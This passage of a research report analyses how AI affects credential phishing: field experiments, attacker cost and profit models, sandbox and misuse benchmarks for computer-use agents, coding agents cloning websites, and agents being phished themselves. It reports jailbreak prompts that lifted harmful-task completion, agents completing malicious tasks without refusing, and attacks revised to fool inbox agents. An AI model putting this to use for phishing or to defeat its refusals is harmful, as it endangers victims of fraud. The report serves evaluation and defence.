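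The AI systems also differed in strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the leading commercial models when Heiding and colleagues ran their experiment, while the Braunschweig system used small local models that struggled to use long profiles. Czybik and colleagues tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people and found that it wrote better profiles than the local models, but they did not measure whether this led to more clicks. Newer models have since replaced all of these models and may write better phishing emails, but neither experiment can show by how much.

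Recruitment explains most of the difference in overall click rates. Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up to receive emails related to their interests, and then received emails about research opportunities. Czybik and colleagues' recipients were employees whom the university had just warned about phishing. Heiding and colleagues' 54% click rate therefore doesn't predict the rate in an ordinary workplace. Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Phish Out of Water*, recorded a click rate of 7.22% among more than 50,000 Walmart employees.

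The volunteers had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, which made it easier for the AI system to find the right person online. A real attacker would often have this information for staff of a known organisation, but not for a list of private email addresses.

The larger study found a human lead of about 14 percentage points. Heiding and colleagues' smaller study could easily have missed a lead of that size, which is well inside the range their data allow. Together, the experiments support the fairly limited conclusion that AI can match a good human template written for a narrow audience, but small models cannot match a skilled person who writes to each target. No field experiment has yet tested a leading model against that kind of human effort with enough recipients to give a clear answer.

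An attacker may not need the AI system to write as well as a person. The Braunschweig researcher took nearly 12 hours to write 100 emails, which drew 24 clicks. The AI system's emails drew 330 clicks because it could write to everyone with a profile, at about three cents an email. The AI system increases throughput for an attacker who would otherwise write by hand, but lowers the success rate per message. It improves both for an attacker who would otherwise send a generic template.

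### Other comparisons

The other large field experiments sent AI-written messages unchanged to many people. Czybik and colleagues summarise several of them. In a study with 36,699 participants, Weinz and colleagues sent AI-written and conventional phishing to employees of three organisations. Click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and the AI messages sometimes did better than conventional ones. Bethany and colleagues tested lateral phishing, in which the message seems to come from inside the recipient's organisation, with 9,129 participants at a university. They found that AI could match human writers.

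These studies make it plausible that a language model can write an ordinary phishing template about as well as a person. That is a modest benefit for an attacker who already has a phishing kit with ready-made templates, though it may be larger for someone who writes poorly in the victim's language.

Security companies have run their own comparisons, which are harder to assess. IBM's *KI gegen menschliche Täuschung* reports that an AI-written email did almost as well as one by IBM's experienced social engineers in a test at a healthcare organisation. Two other organisations had agreed to take part but withdrew after reading the emails because they expected too many employees to fall for them, and their staff may respond differently from those who were tested. IBM also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

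An attacker can respond to a target's doubts in a phone call or chat, but not in a single email. Evidence on live persuasion is more favourable to AI. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Experiments with single emails may therefore miss the setting in which AI has its greatest advantage over people. But changing someone's mind or winning a donation is a different task from impersonating a colleague to obtain a password, because a target may find a request persuasive and still refuse if the sender's address is wrong.

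### Consent, warnings and filters

A phishing experiment has to deceive people, and the steps researchers take to make this acceptable also affect the results. Heiding and colleagues obtained participants' consent to receive emails but didn't tell them that these would be phishing emails or that the researchers would track clicks. Their university's ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told participants everything afterwards. Because the study required consent, it included only volunteers, and they had a reason to expect unfamiliar messages. Their click rates may therefore not apply to employees in general.

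Czybik and colleagues did not ask for consent. Phishing training was compulsory at the university, and the staff's elected council had approved it. Recipients also could not withdraw their data later, because the researchers recorded clicks anonymously to protect employees from reprisals. Without an opt-out, careless, busy and uninterested employees all stayed in the sample, which improved the measurement.

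The researchers justify this partly by saying the university would have sent generic phishing emails anyway, so the study added little risk. That argument is weaker for the spear phishing, because ordinary training would not have involved compiling personal profiles of thousands of employees. To limit the harm, the team kept the data on its own servers, promised to delete it at the end of the study, and read every email before sending, removing four that were inappropriate.

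The university also required a warning, so a week before the first phishing email, staff received a notice with links to training material and instructions to delete suspicious messages without clicking. Czybik and colleagues argue that their click rates are therefore a lower bound, and cite an earlier experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people without a warning clicked more. BIFOLD goes further and suggests that the true effect of AI personalisation is larger than measured.

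The first claim is plausible, but the second does not follow from it. A warning can lower every click rate and still exaggerate the advantage of spear phishing. To use invented figures, if 10% of people would click on a generic message and 15% on a tailored one, a warning that cuts both rates by five points leaves them at 5% and 10%. The ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, although the difference is still five points. At Braunschweig, the human-written generic message closely resembled ones from earlier training, so staff who had just read a reminder may have been especially quick to recognise it.

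As is usual in workplace simulations, the Braunschweig team also had its sending server exempted from the university's mail filter (whitelisted). This probably made little difference, because the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on their attacks. But they note that a defender who noticed the campaign could have blocked it by looking for the recurring sender names. A whitelisted experiment cannot measure how many emails would still have arrived after such a block.

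Heiding and colleagues did not whitelist their emails, so ordinary commercial filters could block them. But they tested the control messages beforehand and dropped or reworded those that filters stopped. Their 12% click rate is therefore for spam that had already passed the filters. No filter blocked an AI-written email, so the study may understate AI's advantage over the original spam, some of which would never have reached an inbox.

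Some researchers avoid deception by asking people to judge messages they know are fake. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) wanted to test emails that mentioned recipients' real colleagues and projects, but decided that sending them to workplaces could put participants, co-workers and employers at risk. Instead, they collected job details from 180 working adults and had GPT-4o write up to eight phishing emails for each person, using more of the details in some emails than in others. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose what they would do with it.

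With each of three increases in personal detail, the rating rose by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of participants saying they would click rose by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the least to the most detailed emails. Participants who would not click were also less likely to say they would report the more detailed emails, which would give an attacker more time before the security team noticed. Participants' comments partly explain why extra information does not always help. Details that fitted their routine made an email more believable, but wrong or vague details exposed it as phishing.

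Francia and colleagues had no human-written emails for comparison, so their study measures the effect of personal detail but not of AI. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), by contrast, one group of participants viewed AI-written emails and another viewed real phishing emails from an industry archive, each mixed with harmless messages. According to the paper's abstract, the AI emails did better on all eight dimensions measured. The archived emails are a weak baseline because attackers wrote them for other recipients.

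Ratings can show which features of a message people notice. They cannot replace click rates, because raters know that every email is fake and have been asked to think about each one, unlike someone clearing an inbox between meetings.

### Where the experiments stop

Both main experiments measured clicks but not password submissions, because the links led to training material or a survey instead of a login page. The increase in stolen credentials could be smaller than the increase in clicks if the extra people who click stop at the login page, or larger if people who trust the message pay less attention to the page. Heiding and colleagues list what happens after the click as a subject for future research.

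One study's research tool had some features of an agent, since it searched the web repeatedly and stopped when it had found enough about a person, usually after two to five sources. But it read pages as text and sent emails through ordinary mailing software. The Braunschweig system was closer to a fixed script, with language models handling the steps that required reading or writing. Neither system worked through a screen, logged in to a service or did anything with a victim's account.

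A computer-use agent could extend the research stage to websites that these systems did not reach. Czybik and colleagues left out pages that need a login or load their content dynamically, including much of LinkedIn and Facebook, because collecting them would cost more and carry a greater risk of detection. To test whether an agent's access to such pages raises the click rate, researchers would need to give the same model two sets of information about similar recipients, one from ordinary web searches and one from the agent. Any difference in clicks would then come from the agent's research rather than the quality of the writing.

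## What each success costs the attacker

An AI system can lower the success rate of phishing and still help the attacker by making each success cheaper, as happened in the Braunschweig experiment.

### Cost per click

The researcher at Braunschweig spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on the human-written spear phishing. Czybik and colleagues put the AI system's cost at about $120 for 4,010 emails. Web searches cost $20, and the rest was for 50.5 hours on a graphics card at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

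The table prices the researcher's time at two hourly wages from Heiding and colleagues' cost model, $34.55 (the US average in January 2024) and $2.25 (their estimate of the global average).

| Method | Cost per email | Emails sent | Clicks | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human at $34.55 an hour | $4.03 | 100 | 24 | $16.80 |
| Human at $2.25 an hour | $0.26 | 100 | 24 | $1.09 |
| AI system | $0.03 | 3,310 | 330 | $0.30 |

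The human's clicks cost about 56 times as much as the AI system's at the US wage, but less than four times as much at the global wage. The AI system got about two-fifths as many clicks per email, so its clicks cost less as long as its emails cost less than two-fifths as much as the human's. The human's clicks would cost less only at a wage below about 62 cents an hour.

The $0.30 per click covers only searching and computing. If someone spent one minute checking each AI email before sending it, the cost per click would rise to about $6 at the US wage. The paper's introduction gives a higher budget of $150 for the 3,310 emails, or $0.45 per click. Neither change makes the human cheaper than the AI system at the US wage. At $2.25 an hour, checking would bring the AI system's cost per click to between $0.68 and $0.83, depending on the budget used, which is not far below the human's $1.09.

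Cost per click is the wrong measure for an attacker who wants one particular person's account. That attacker can't make up for a low success rate by emailing thousands of other people, and may be willing to pay $4 for the better email.

The comparison also changes if the attacker would otherwise send a generic template. Writing one takes little time, and the cost of that time is negligible across thousands of copies. That leaves the cost of sending, which Heiding and colleagues put at about one cent per email. At that price, the human-written password notice cost about $0.21 per click among people with public profiles. Adding the same cent to each AI email brings the cost of the AI emails to $0.40 per click.

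The AI system had a lower success rate than the human spear phisher but also a lower cost per click. Its success rate and cost per click were both higher than the template's. For an extra three cents per email over the template, the attacker got about five more clicks per 100 emails, or one more click for every $0.57. Personalisation could still pay for an attacker with a limited list of targets, depending on what a click is worth.

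### A model of the phisher's hourly profit

Heiding and colleagues try to answer that with an economic model. The expected revenue from one message is m × p × q, where m is the payoff from a successful attack, p is the probability of a click and q is the conversion rate, the share of clicks that end in a gain. The cost is the time spent on the message, t, multiplied by the hourly wage w, plus a fixed cost C. The wage stands for what the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job. Profit per hour is therefore

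(mpq − C) / t − w.

They set the payoff at $136 and use conversion rates of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%. An AI email takes one minute of human time and has a fixed cost of five cents, of which four are for the language models and one is for sending. An expert email takes 30 minutes and has a fixed cost of one cent.

At the middle conversion rate, an AI email with a 53.8% chance of a click brings in $1.72 on average, or $1.67 after fixed costs. Sixty of them an hour make about $100, which is $65.7 more than the US wage. An expert email also brings in about $1.72 after fixed costs, but the expert writes only two an hour. That makes $3.44 an hour, $31.1 less than the expert would earn in an ordinary job at the US wage.

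| Conversion rate | Expert, US wage | AI alone, US wage | Expert, $2.25 wage | AI alone, $2.25 wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | −$33.7 | −$11.2 | −$1.4 | $21.1 |
| 2.35% | −$31.1 | $65.7 | $1.2 | $98.0 |
| 7.9% | −$22.9 | $309.6 | $9.4 | $341.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, AI increases profit by up to 50 times for large campaigns. This ratio is a poor summary because the expert's profit is so close to zero. At the $2.25 wage, profit with AI is about 82 times the expert's at the middle conversion rate and 36 times at the highest. At the US wage, the expert never makes a profit, so the ratio is meaningless.

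Nearly all of the gap between AI and the expert comes from counting 30 minutes of work for each expert email. The expert email in the experiment was a single template sent to 24 recipients, so the published comparison combines the click rate of a template with the labour of individual research. Thirty minutes is reasonable for an individually researched email, since the researchers took about 34 minutes on each of the four they prepared by hand. If 30 minutes of work is instead spread over the 24 recipients, the expert's result at the US wage and middle conversion rate changes from a loss of $31 an hour to a profit of about $48.

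Heiding and colleagues reply, in effect, that one template can't serve a large and varied group. That is reasonable for the expert email, but it doesn't justify assigning 15 minutes of labour to each control spam message. Bulk phishers send thousands of identical copies, so their labour per copy is close to zero. The model's finding that AI is always more profitable than ordinary phishing depends on that 15-minute figure.

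### Development cost and scale

Someone also has to build the AI system. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours, based on five hours a week for a year. At $62 an hour, the average they give for a machine learning engineer, that comes to $16,120.

Dividing this sum by the profit per target gives the number of targets an attacker needs to break even. At the $2.25 wage, the paper's figures are 2,832 targets for the highest conversion rate, 9,878 for the middle one and 45,860 for the lowest. The same calculation at the US wage gives about 3,100 for the highest rate and 14,700 for the middle one. At the lowest rate, a US-based attacker would never recover the investment, because each email would cost more than it earned.

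Those figures compare AI phishing with an ordinary job. According to the paper, AI also beats a human expert at around 5,000 targets, regardless of the conversion rate, but the paper's own inputs imply a much higher threshold. At the $2.25 wage, AI saves only about $1.04 per target compared with the expert, so it would take roughly 15,500 targets to repay $16,120.

The $16,120 development cost may be an overestimate for many attackers, however. The calculation uses an American engineer's wage for the builder but $2.25 an hour for the operator. If the builder also earned $2.25 an hour, development would cost $585 and the middle break-even point would fall to about 360 targets. A developer could also sell the tool, as the makers of phishing kits do. Split among 100 customers, $16,120 is about $161 each, and a customer who rents the tool needs no programming skill.

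### The conversion rate and the payoff

The conversion rate is the least certain input. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate for phishing, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, where a conversion is typically a purchase. The median across industries is 2.35%, with real estate the lowest and food and drink the highest. They acknowledge that the rate for phishing could be higher, if people who click are easier to deceive again, or lower, if some notice the fraud on the next page.

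In Fortra's workplace simulations, people submitted credentials after about 37 of every 100 clicks. If 2.35% of clicks led to money, about one in 16 submissions did. That could be right, but no data support it over one in five or one in 100. Whether AI phishing is profitable for someone who could earn a US wage instead depends on which rate is used.

The $136 payoff also has a weak basis, since Heiding and colleagues took it from an industry web page. Elad's *Phishing Statistics By Types, Country and Age Group* (2023) gives the same figure, along with total losses of $44.2 million and 323,972 victims in 2021. Dividing the losses by the number of victims gives $136. Bright Defense's *250+ Phishing Statistics* (2026) attributes the victim count to the FBI's 2021 internet crime report.

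The average loss is much larger in more recent FBI figures. *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (Strozniak, 2026) reports 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints with losses of $215 million, or about $1,120 per complaint. With that payoff and the middle conversion rate, AI phishing would earn about $815 an hour above the US wage, and the expert's shortfall would shrink from $31 to $6. The break-even point at the $2.25 wage would fall from 9,878 targets to about 1,140.

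An average loss per complaint is still a poor estimate of what an attacker earns. People who lost nothing have less reason to complain, which raises the average. Some gains from phishing are recorded under other crimes. Techlicious notes that criminals can later use phished accounts for identity theft and other financial fraud. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, lists $3 billion in losses for 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals use or imitate a company's email accounts to divert payments. Some of those cases presumably began with a stolen password. The attacker may also receive much less than the victim loses, for instance by selling the password to someone else.

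### Labour after the click

The model includes the cost of research and writing but assumes that turning a click into money takes no time. Heiding and colleagues say this probably makes their profit estimates too high. For computer-use agents it is the most important omission, because the work after the click is mostly operating software.

Suppose that each converted click requires an hour of manual work, a figure that neither experiment measured. At the middle conversion rate, 60 AI emails produce about 32 clicks and 0.76 conversions, so the attacker works 1.76 hours instead of one to earn the same $100. That is $57 an hour, which cuts the margin over the US wage from $65.7 to about $22. An agent that did the manual work at negligible cost would bring the margin back to $65.7.

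In this example a chatbot could supply everything up to the $22, and computer use would add the remaining $43 or so.

The same hour makes almost no difference to the expert, whose shortfall stays at about $31. The work after the click is about 2% of total labour for someone who spends 30 minutes on every email, and 43% for someone whose AI system writes the emails. An agent that handles captured accounts is therefore worth most to attackers who have already automated the earlier stages, including those who use bulk mailers and phishing kits.

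One hour per *converted* click may also be too low, because attackers can't tell in advance which accounts will yield money. If 37% of clicks produced credentials and each set took ten minutes to try, the 60 emails would create about two hours of extra work. That would wipe out the entire $65.7 and leave the attacker about $1 an hour worse off than in an ordinary job. But some kits already separate valid from invalid logins automatically, so an evaluator should count only the time the attacker still spends.

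Besides saving time, an agent could raise the conversion rate by searching accounts the attacker would not get to. An evaluator could measure both effects by giving each group the same test accounts and recording how many yield a gain and how many hours of human work that takes.

### Costs that an agent adds

The first cost of using an agent is failed runs. As an invented example, suppose each attempt costs $2 in computing, needs five minutes of checking and succeeds one time in four. At the US wage of $34.55 an hour, a completed task costs about $19.50, which is less than an hour of manual work. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, the cost rises to about $39, and manual work is cheaper. For someone who values an hour at $2.25, manual work is cheaper at either success rate.

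The calculation also assumes that the attacker can retry after a failure. On a real account, a clumsy attempt may trigger a lock or alert the owner. If a converted click is worth $136 and an agent saves an hour of US labour on it, the agent stops being worthwhile once its mistakes lose about a quarter of the conversions a person would have achieved. At the $2.25 wage, it stops being worthwhile at a loss of 2%. An attacker with far more accounts than time could tolerate higher losses, since many of those accounts would otherwise go unused.

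Human supervision can catch mistakes, but it quickly becomes the largest expense. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, checking an email took about a minute even when it needed no changes. In their model, profit with a human in the loop is $7.4 an hour at the US wage, compared with $65.7 for AI alone, and the checking brought no measurable gain in clicks. The $7.4 figure may be too high, because putting the paper's average of 4 minutes and 24 seconds per checked email into the formula gives a loss of about $11 an hour. The researchers may have calculated an hourly profit for each email and then averaged those figures, which gives extra weight to the emails that took the least time.

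An attacker can also lose the accounts an agent depends on. These may include accounts with the model provider, email services, and websites that require a login. Heiding and colleagues assume that spam filters flag a sending domain after about 100 emails and that a new one costs about $1. Losing access to the model could interrupt the whole operation, though running a weaker local model would avoid that risk.

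Blocking phishing emails raises the attacker's cost per success. If the filter at Braunschweig had blocked half of the AI emails, each click would have cost $0.60 instead of $0.30. If it had blocked 90%, each click would have cost $3, close to the $3.20 that a click is worth in Heiding and colleagues' model at the middle conversion rate. Such filtering need not be expensive, since they estimate that screening 1,000 emails with a language model costs $3 to $9.

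## Sandbox tests of agents carrying out the steps of an attack

Researchers can study what an attacker does after a victim clicks without putting anyone at risk. They give an agent imitation websites and test accounts in a closed environment, called a sandbox, and check what it can do. The best agents now finish up to 44% of long office tasks in such tests, and agents built on 2025 models completed many short malicious tasks. But few of the tests have a person or a script attempt the same task for comparison, so they measure what agents can do rather than how much attackers would gain from them.

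### How a closed test works

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary computer work from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, is a good example of how researchers build a sandbox test. Its developers run their own versions of 31 web services, including an email inbox, a bank and a team chat. Each task starts with prepared files, messages and accounts that have consistent names and dates. The agent receives a goal and works from screenshots until it finishes or reaches 500 steps. In some tasks, new messages arrive partway through or the agent can ask a simulated user questions.

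When the agent stops, a program compares the final state of the files and accounts with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task. An AI model judges what a program can't easily check, such as whether an email suits its context. These judgments make up about 12% of the total score.

A success check can pass a failed attempt or reject a successful one. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the program looks only at the waypoints, an agent can get credit for a driving route. A rigid check can also reject a correct answer because of a harmless formatting difference. The developers looked for both problems by having people solve the tasks and by inspecting what several agents did. In another benchmark, WeaveBench, the judge examines logs and the agent's actions as well as the final state, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). In a test of account takeover,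 a sound check would be whether the agent retrieved a marker planted inside the account, since an agent may wrongly report that it logged in.

Testers need to run each task several times because an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. With one run per task, a 50% success rate could mean either that the agent completes every task half the time, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest. A second attempt at each failed task would raise the success rate to 75% in the first case but leave it at 50% in the second.

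A sandbox also removes some obstacles. *OSWorld 2.0* hosts its own sites partly to avoid the changing layouts and anti-bot blocks of live ones. An attacker's agent would face both on live services, so it will probably do worse there than in the sandbox.

### How well agents operate computers

Epoch AI, a research organisation, defines the benchmark's two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes per task.

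The table combines results from the benchmark's paper, from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes an agent of that name, and from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*. The last figure comes from OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model.

| Agent | Full completion | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
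| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | *Qwen-CUA* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |

The best full-completion score has more than doubled since June 2026. The exact increase is uncertain because the leaderboard lists two scores for Claude Opus 5 at its maximum effort setting, 13 points apart. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, identifies the lower one as Snorkel AI's independent run. It also notes that recent figures from OpenAI and Google are self-reported partial scores on a subset of the tasks, so Astra's 72.6% is not comparable with the 44.3% for Opus 5.

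Full completion is usually the relevant score for an account takeover. An agent that opens the login page and enters the password but gets stuck at a request for a code has passed several checkpoints without getting into the account. The partial score is more useful if a person will finish the job, though an agent that passes half the checkpoints may not have done half the work.

These tasks are also long, taking a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of those that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes. The median task in the original OSWorld took about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in a revised version of it. Signing in to one account is closer to a two-minute task, while searching an unfamiliar mailbox for something valuable could take hours.

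The agents usually failed because they lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task or skipped checking their work, and seldom because they couldn't click or type. They also spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from and repairing mistakes, which would be a serious weakness in an agent using a stolen account.

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 for each task it fully completed. The much weaker MiniMax M3 completed 4.6% of tasks, but at $2.40 per attempt, each completed task cost about $52. Hiring a person for the median task would cost about $55 at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, or $3.60 at $2.25 an hour. This comparison is biased in the agents' favor, because they did better on shorter tasks and someone would have to check which attempts had worked. Agent costs may have fallen since June. OpenAI estimates that Astra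 takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Refusal, ability and uplift

Misuse benchmarks give agents harmful tasks. Tian and colleagues tested nine models on 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or finding login keys stored on a machine. Each agent had one attempt of up to 15 steps, and a program checked the result, for example whether the firewall was off. When the models used a terminal, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 90% of the tasks and GPT-5 completed 42%, the lowest rate.

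A failed task could mean that the model refused or that it tried and couldn't do it. The researchers separated these for Claude 3.7 Sonnet by writing harmless tasks with the same structure and difficulty. The model refused none of them and completed 82.7%, compared with 59.6% of the malicious ones. If r is the refusal rate and s is the success rate when the model is willing, the observed success rate is

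(1 − r) × s.

With s at 82.7%, an observed rate of 59.6% implies that the model refused about 28% of the malicious tasks, assuming it refused easy and hard ones equally often.

Neither r nor s measures uplift, which depends on what the attacker could do without the agent. Disabling a firewall takes one command, which a competent attacker already knows and can put in a script. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten is less reliable than that script. Someone who doesn't know the command might benefit from the agent, but could probably also get the command from a chatbot.

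When GPT-5 had to use a screen and mouse instead of a terminal, its success rate fell from 42% to 21%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 65% to 17%. The screen results matter more for credential phishing, but they are also more likely to be out of date, because newer models can be much better at using a screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on the tasks by screen was 44 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

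Refusal rates depend on when researchers measure them. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that some agents accepted a harmful task at the first step and refused partway through. A test that stops after the first response would miss those refusals. Several open-source agents in the study never refused.

An attacker can choose an agent that doesn't refuse, so a commercial model's refusals reduce uplift only if the alternatives are less capable. In June 2026, the alternatives were much less capable at long computer tasks. The open-source models in *OSWorld 2.0* fully completed at most 4.6% of the tasks, compared with 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. To measure how much refusals reduce uplift, an evaluator therefore needs to test both the model that refuses and the most capable model that doesn't.

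Tests can also understate a model's ability if it refuses some tasks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in AgentHarm, an older benchmark, GPT-4o completed 48–55% of harmful tasks when asked directly and 73% when researchers used prompts designed to defeat its refusals. A developer can avoid this problem by testing a version of the model without safeguards.

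Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models, which is evidence about its willingness to help attackers. Anthropic also tested a version with no safeguards on online influence campaigns. It scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and partly because the targets were simulated. A similar version could be tested on the stages of credential phishing in a sandbox and compared with people using kits and scripts, which would come closer to measuring uplift.

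### Phishing websites made by coding agents

Malloy and Bissyande (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, directly tested one step of credential phishing. They gave 40 models a picture of a website and asked each to copy it, using five prompts per model, for 200 runs in total. The models worked as coding agents in an ordinary code editor, where they could create files and run commands without a person's approval. They therefore operated software mostly by writing code rather than clicking through a screen.

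A run succeeded if the code started without errors and displayed a page on the researchers' own computer. The success rates in the results table, which covers 37 models, work out to 82 working pages in 185 runs (44%). Nine models succeeded with all five prompts and 16 with none. The researchers did not repair nearly working code, because they wanted to imitate a user who can't program.

Many of the working pages looked little like the original. Malloy and Bissyande compared screenshots pixel by pixel, then rescaled the results so that the closest match scored 100% and the most distant 0%. GPT-5-Codex scored 100%, though its copies were not necessarily perfect. It produced a working page in only two of its five runs. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in all five and scored 92% for similarity. Only four models, all made by OpenAI, scored above 31%. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a working page every time but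 scored 20%.

It is also unclear how well pixel similarity predicts whether a page would fool anyone. Moving a logo slightly could change many pixels without making an employee suspicious, while a nearly perfect copy might fail because the web address is wrong.

The success rate counts both refusal and inability as failure. The paper says in its methods that no model refused, but in its results it attributes the failures of Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 to refusals. Both models had a success rate of 0%, as did Meta's Llama models, which mostly described how to write the code instead of writing it. The prompts presented the request as legitimate, so the study doesn't show how models would respond to an openly criminal one.

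The study did not compare the agents with people or phishing kits. An agent that copies a well-known page gives an attacker little beyond what a kit already provides, but it could add more for a small company's own portal, which kits are unlikely to include. Every model in the table spent 15 minutes or less on the work, which may well be faster than a person writing the page by hand. But a chatbot running on the same model could write much of the same code for a person to assemble.

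A test of uplift could use a fictional company's portal. All participants would have a phishing kit, and some would also have a chatbot or a coding agent. Researchers would record how long each participant took to produce a working page, then show the pages to consenting volunteers and count how many entered test credentials.

### Trying stolen passwords on many services

Push Security, which sells protection against account takeover, is among those who argue that computer-use agents would let attackers try stolen credentials on many more services. The argument is plausible because people reuse passwords, and an agent could find the right fields on each new service without someone having to adapt a login script.

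Using an agent instead of a script saves the attacker money only if they want to try few enough credentials at each service. Suppose a script costs F to prepare and almost nothing to run, while an agent needs no preparation but costs c per login attempt. The agent is cheaper only when the attacker makes fewer than F/c attempts at that service.

Suppose, for illustration, that a script takes an hour to prepare, the attacker values that hour at $34.55, and the agent costs 50 cents per attempt. The agent is then cheaper for up to 69 attempts. If a chatbot cuts the preparation to ten minutes, the limit falls to 11. If the preparation still takes an hour but the attacker values that hour at only $2.25, the limit is four. Agents are therefore unlikely to replace scripts for trying millions of leaked passwords at one large service. They would be more useful to someone with a handful of captured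 passwords and hundreds of small services where they might also work.

The evidence for the claim is indirect, because benchmarks show that agents can handle unfamiliar pages but don't measure how many working logins an attacker would find for a given sum. Researchers could measure this by building several hundred imitation services with different login pages and planting accounts so that a known share of the test passwords works. Given the same money and time, one group would adapt existing scripts by hand, another would have a chatbot write them, and a third would use an agent running on the same model as the chatbot.

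The main result would be the number of working logins found per dollar. The researchers should also count locked accounts and valid passwords that the agent reported as invalid because it misread the page. Some of the services should have limits on login attempts, bot detection and multi-factor authentication. The claim would be well supported if the agent group found clearly more logins than the chatbot group on services with these defences. If its advantage appeared only on undefended pages, the result would be weak evidence about the services most people use.

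### Simulated victims

A sandbox contains no people to deceive, so some researchers use language models to play the victims. Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, built a simulated company from the Enron emails, a public archive of about 34,000 messages among 149 people. Each simulated employee had a persona, an email history and instructions to watch for phishing. Other agents sent phishing emails from compromised accounts inside the company, and an attack succeeded if the recipient chose to click a link or open an attachment.

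The researchers used AUC to measure how well recipients distinguished phishing from genuine email, where 1 is perfect discrimination and 0.5 is guessing. AUC was 0.81 when attackers chose a colleague at random and 0.73 when they chose the account owner's most frequent contact. It fell to 0.46, no better than guessing, when the email came from the account of a manager two levels up.

Real employees may well be vulnerable to an email from a senior manager, but the simulation can't establish how vulnerable because it had no human participants to check the answers against. Miao and colleagues also found that simulated employees sent too many emails unless a statistical model controlled when they acted, and suggest that training models to be helpful made them too responsive. A simulated recipient with the same tendency might click too readily, but the instruction to watch for phishing could make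 it click too rarely, so the direction of the error is unknown.

Simulated recipients may also be too similar. Giving one model 149 personas doesn't guarantee that its responses vary as much as real employees' responses do.

Researchers could check simulated victims against phishing simulations that employers have run, such as the one with ten lures at UC San Diego Health. If the simulated victims ranked those lures in the right order but clicked on half of all messages, they could help researchers choose lures to study but not estimate an attacker's success rate. The check would need lures whose results were not in the model's training data.

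*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) mentions two other systems of this kind. SE-VSim simulates whole conversations between an attacker and a victim, and PhishSim checks whether the simulated victim submits credentials. Most field experiments leave out that last stage, but PhishSim's results still need to be checked against how real people behave.

### When the agent is the victim

Many tests involving agents and phishing treat the agent as the target. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), 64 of 300 tasks involve credential phishing that an agent comes across while following a harmless instruction. *RiOSWorld* (2025) exposes agents to phishing emails and links, and scores whether the agent intended the risky action separately from whether it completed it. SCAM, a benchmark from the password-manager company 1Password, tests whether agents fall for phishing and other deception during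 ordinary work. A poor result on these tests means that someone who relies on the agent is at risk, but it doesn't show whether the agent would help a criminal deceive a person.

*AgentPhishing* (October 2026) shows how much such results depend on the emails. The agent acts as an inbox assistant and chooses what to do with each message. Its detection rate, D, is the share of phishing emails that it reports, archives, ignores or unsubscribes from. Its compliance rate, C, is the share for which it drafts an unsafe reply or chooses to click a link or provide information. The benchmark scores these choices without carrying them out.

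All six agents in the first experiment detected every phishing email from older public collections and complied with none. Tan and colleagues then used AI models to write new emails and revise the writing instructions according to how each agent responded. They combined the results into a susceptibility score,

0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁),

where F₁ is a measure of classification accuracy that also penalises false alarms on harmless email. The score for Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.12 on the new emails before this revision and 0.95 afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little. In an evaluation of nine agents, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

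The revision process shows an AI system improving an attack, but no person had the same chance to test emails on the agent and rewrite them. The gain over unrevised emails may come from the repeated feedback, which a human attacker could also use.

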